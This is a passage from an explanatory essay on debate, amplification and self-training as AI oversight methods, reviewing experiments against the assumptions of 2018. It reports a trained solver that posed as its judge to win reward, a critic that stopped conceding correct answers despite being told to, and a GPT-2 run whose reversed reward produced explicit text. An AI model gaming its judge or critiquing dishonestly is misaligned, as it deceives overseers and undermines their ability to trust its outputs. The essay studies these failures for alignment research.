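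In each debate, the learner spoke twice and wrote two alternatives for every speech. This gave one pair of first speeches and, after each of those, a pair of second speeches. The judge's confidence at the end of each branch showed which speech in a pair worked better. With three pairs for each side of 1,252 questions, each of the two training rounds had 7,512 pairs. The learner trained on these pairs by a form of direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better output in a pair without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

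The final model won 82.5 per cent of its debates against the version from before self-play. When two copies of the final model debated each other, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often than with the earlier version. Training a single "consultant" to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried to find out why debate helped. Across all stages of training, the judge's accuracy was

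- 68 per cent with one consultant;
- 72 per cent with a consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged;
- 75 per cent when the judge read both consultants together;
- 77 per cent with debaters, who could read and answer each other's first speeches.

Most of the advantage therefore came from the judge hearing both sides. Debates in which each debater gave one speech, with no chance to reply, were just as accurate as those with two speeches each. Self-play made the debaters quote the story 96 per cent more, which helps a judge who can't read it. But the 2018 argument depends on debaters refuting lies, and refutation showed little sign of affecting the verdicts.

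The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues is closer to the original game in one respect, because the model had to find its own answers. It also provided evidence about a 2018 worry that self-play might cycle between honesty and lying. The researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. Both improved until about 40 per cent of the way through training, then levelled off, with no clear cycles.

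In their runs without a critic, the solver was fluent enough to add remarks to its solutions that looked like the judge's own comments. By 30 per cent of the way through training it did this about 90 per cent of the time. When it faced a critic, it didn't do this late in training. The critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it earned reward only by defeating the solver, and by the end it rarely conceded.

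It is still unclear how much self-play adds once the players are good at language. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 by selecting outputs instead of training the model. For each of 28 programming, logic and proof problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500 a problem. The group then picked the outputs that did best with a weaker judge. Having a critic generally led to more correct solutions, but picking the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference.

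Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. The difference in methods may explain the disagreement. Picking from 50 ordinary solutions can't produce a trick that works on every problem, like posing as the judge, whereas reinforcement learning can discover one and use it everywhere. A fixed critic may be enough when solutions are only picked from a sample, but too weak when the solver is trained with reinforcement learning.

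A critic can also fail because the judge doesn't use its objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of untrained debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. Debate helped three of the judges tell right answers from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

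The 2018 debate design was meant to build the debaters' abilities from scratch through self-play. In these experiments, most of the ability came from pretraining, and the measured gains from learning to debate were a few percentage points. The opponent mainly helped protect the judge, at least when the game was well balanced.

### Loops that train a model on its own work

Amplification's other half, in which a model learns from an improved version of its own work, has relatives among language models too. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a loop in which a model writes short programs that transform strings of text, an exact interpreter checks them, and the model trains on the results. No person or stronger model takes part. (The word "amplifies" in the title means that each round brings some improvement, and has nothing to do with H and X.)

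Every round helped, but the gains didn't accelerate, and there is reason to doubt that the model learned anything new. When each model got several attempts at a problem and needed only one to succeed, the trained model did better with few attempts, but the original overtook it with enough of them. The loop had made rare successes common without adding programs that the original could never have written. We would expect this from the formula for the ideal GPT-2, although the loop uses a different method. The result covers only one small domain, and loops in general don't have this limit. AlphaZero started with no good moves to choose from and still became the strongest chess player in the world.

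*ReSAIL* (2026) studies self-distillation, in which a model first acts with the help of extra information and then learns to act the same way without it. The assisted model corresponds to H's team, and the unassisted one to X. With a four-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks, repeating the cycle didn't reliably improve performance further, and performance could collapse. The paper's proposed remedy reduced the problem. In October 2018, X had improved steadily over several levels of difficulty, but H's rules for combining answers were always correct. Neither of these newer loops has an H to supply such rules, so they are weak evidence about how the full 2018 scheme would do with a language model.

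### The assumptions of 2018, one at a time

Distillation and reinforcement learning from judgments both remained in use after the change, but none of the systems described above begins its alignment training from random weights. The language model itself still starts from random weights, but it is first trained to predict text, before any overseer judges its output.

Pretraining also made it much easier to learn how to divide up a task. The language model trained in 2025 to call itself on parts of a task saw at most 300 × 64 = 19,200 examples, about as many as H' had needed for the harder puzzles, but it imitated another model instead of a person. In the 2018 design, the goal was only implicit in how H divided questions and combined the answers. If a pretrained model divides the question in its own way, the method saves H's time but loses some of the information about the goal that H was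 there to provide.

Training on easy tasks before hard ones is still useful, but for a different reason. The 2018 network had to practise on small puzzles before it could learn large ones, whereas GPT-3 could write some sort of summary at any level from the start. Wu and colleagues still began with single passages because a summary of bad summaries is worthless, and judging it would have wasted the labellers' time. The order now depends more on the structure of the task than on the model's progress, and models don't gain abilities in the order a person would find easy. Self-play was supposed to give debate its own progression from easy to hard, but in the mathematics experiment that progression ended when both players stopped improving.

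In 2018, ordinary conversation was a distant goal, to be attempted after simpler tasks with pixels and permutations. Training now starts with pretrained language models, so debaters can write fluent sentences before their first debate. This makes it possible to run debates in ordinary language, but it also makes the results harder to trust, because a persuasive model can argue convincingly for a false answer.

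Models can now also do difficult work. Elasky and colleagues write that the best models rival the best people on tasks where a program can check the result, and that models do well on tests of broad knowledge but lag behind in areas such as creative writing and experimental design. A test of whether people can divide up a hard question, such as how to plan a bus network, no longer has to fail because the model knows nothing about buses.

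A model can finish a person's task without imitating the person. A programming problem has an answer that a program can check, and a model may reach it by any route. H', by contrast, has to ask what H would have asked. These results therefore don't refute the old claim that imitation is harder than skill, at least for faithful imitation. But few people in the 2018 discussions expected rough imitation of nearly everyone to come so early and be so useful. People had already written an enormous amount of data about human behaviour for other reasons, although one participant in 2019 had called such data "specific and expensive".

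The last assumption, seldom stated because it seemed obvious, was that agents would be too weak to do harm early in training. A random network that learns from a faulty reward mostly produces nonsense, but a pretrained model can learn to write harmful text fluently, as happened by accident in the GPT-2 experiments. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still kept the model close to natural English. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. They proposed that labellers should be able to stop a run themselves.

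### Does a capable start undermine the safety argument?

Christiano's inductive argument required a trustworthy person to train the first agent, and each overseer to stay stronger than the agent it trained. A pretrained model meets neither condition, because it gets its abilities from predicting what millions of people wrote, including liars and fraudsters, and it may know more than its overseer about many subjects before the overseer first judges its output.

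Christiano and colleagues also wanted X to learn the goal while it became competent, in contrast to training a capable agent to maximise a specified reward. With pretraining, a model gains most of its competence before it learns the goal. The solver that posed as its judge illustrates the risk. It could already write English and needed only an incentive to pose as the judge, whereas a network that started from random weights would have had to learn a great deal of English first, and its overseer might have corrected it many times along the way.

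There is also a good case for starting with a pretrained model. A weak starting agent offered only temporary protection, since the chain was supposed to end with agents far more capable than people. The collapsed version, which Christiano expected people to use in practice, had already given up much of the gradual build-up. A random agent also starts with no information about what people want, and has to learn it from the same scarce judgments as everything else. A pretrained model has already been trained on text about cruelty, promises and fairness. Zhu had argued that even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they don't want an AI to manipulate them, and pretraining supplies a much better one. Training might still fail to make the system act on this knowledge.

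Kenton and colleagues tested something close to this by telling the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did so, and sometimes mentioned the instruction in its solution. As training continued, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a solver with ordinary instructions. This is encouraging for training that starts from a model with unknown faults, although an instruction in a prompt is a mild fault compared with a goal acquired in training. The same kind of pressure from reward also overrode the critic's instruction to be honest.

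On balance, starting with a capable model weakens the 2018 argument. The induction needs a trustworthy first agent, and the original plan had a way to produce one, at least in theory. Developers who begin with a pretrained model need either separate evidence that it is trustworthy or an overseer good enough to catch it if it isn't. Amplification and debate may still help with this oversight, which doesn't require the agent to have ever been weak.

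Part of the old chain could also return if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, much as A₀ was supposed to help H train A₁. Kenton and colleagues think this would be a natural approach. Christiano had said he would be surprised to see a sequence of separate agents work in practice, but companies now produce such a sequence by releasing new models. A₁ was supposed to get its abilities from its overseer, whereas a new language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and nothing in pretraining prevents it from becoming more capable than its judge. In the mathematics experiment, the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The solver started slightly below the judge and overtook it after a small amount of training.
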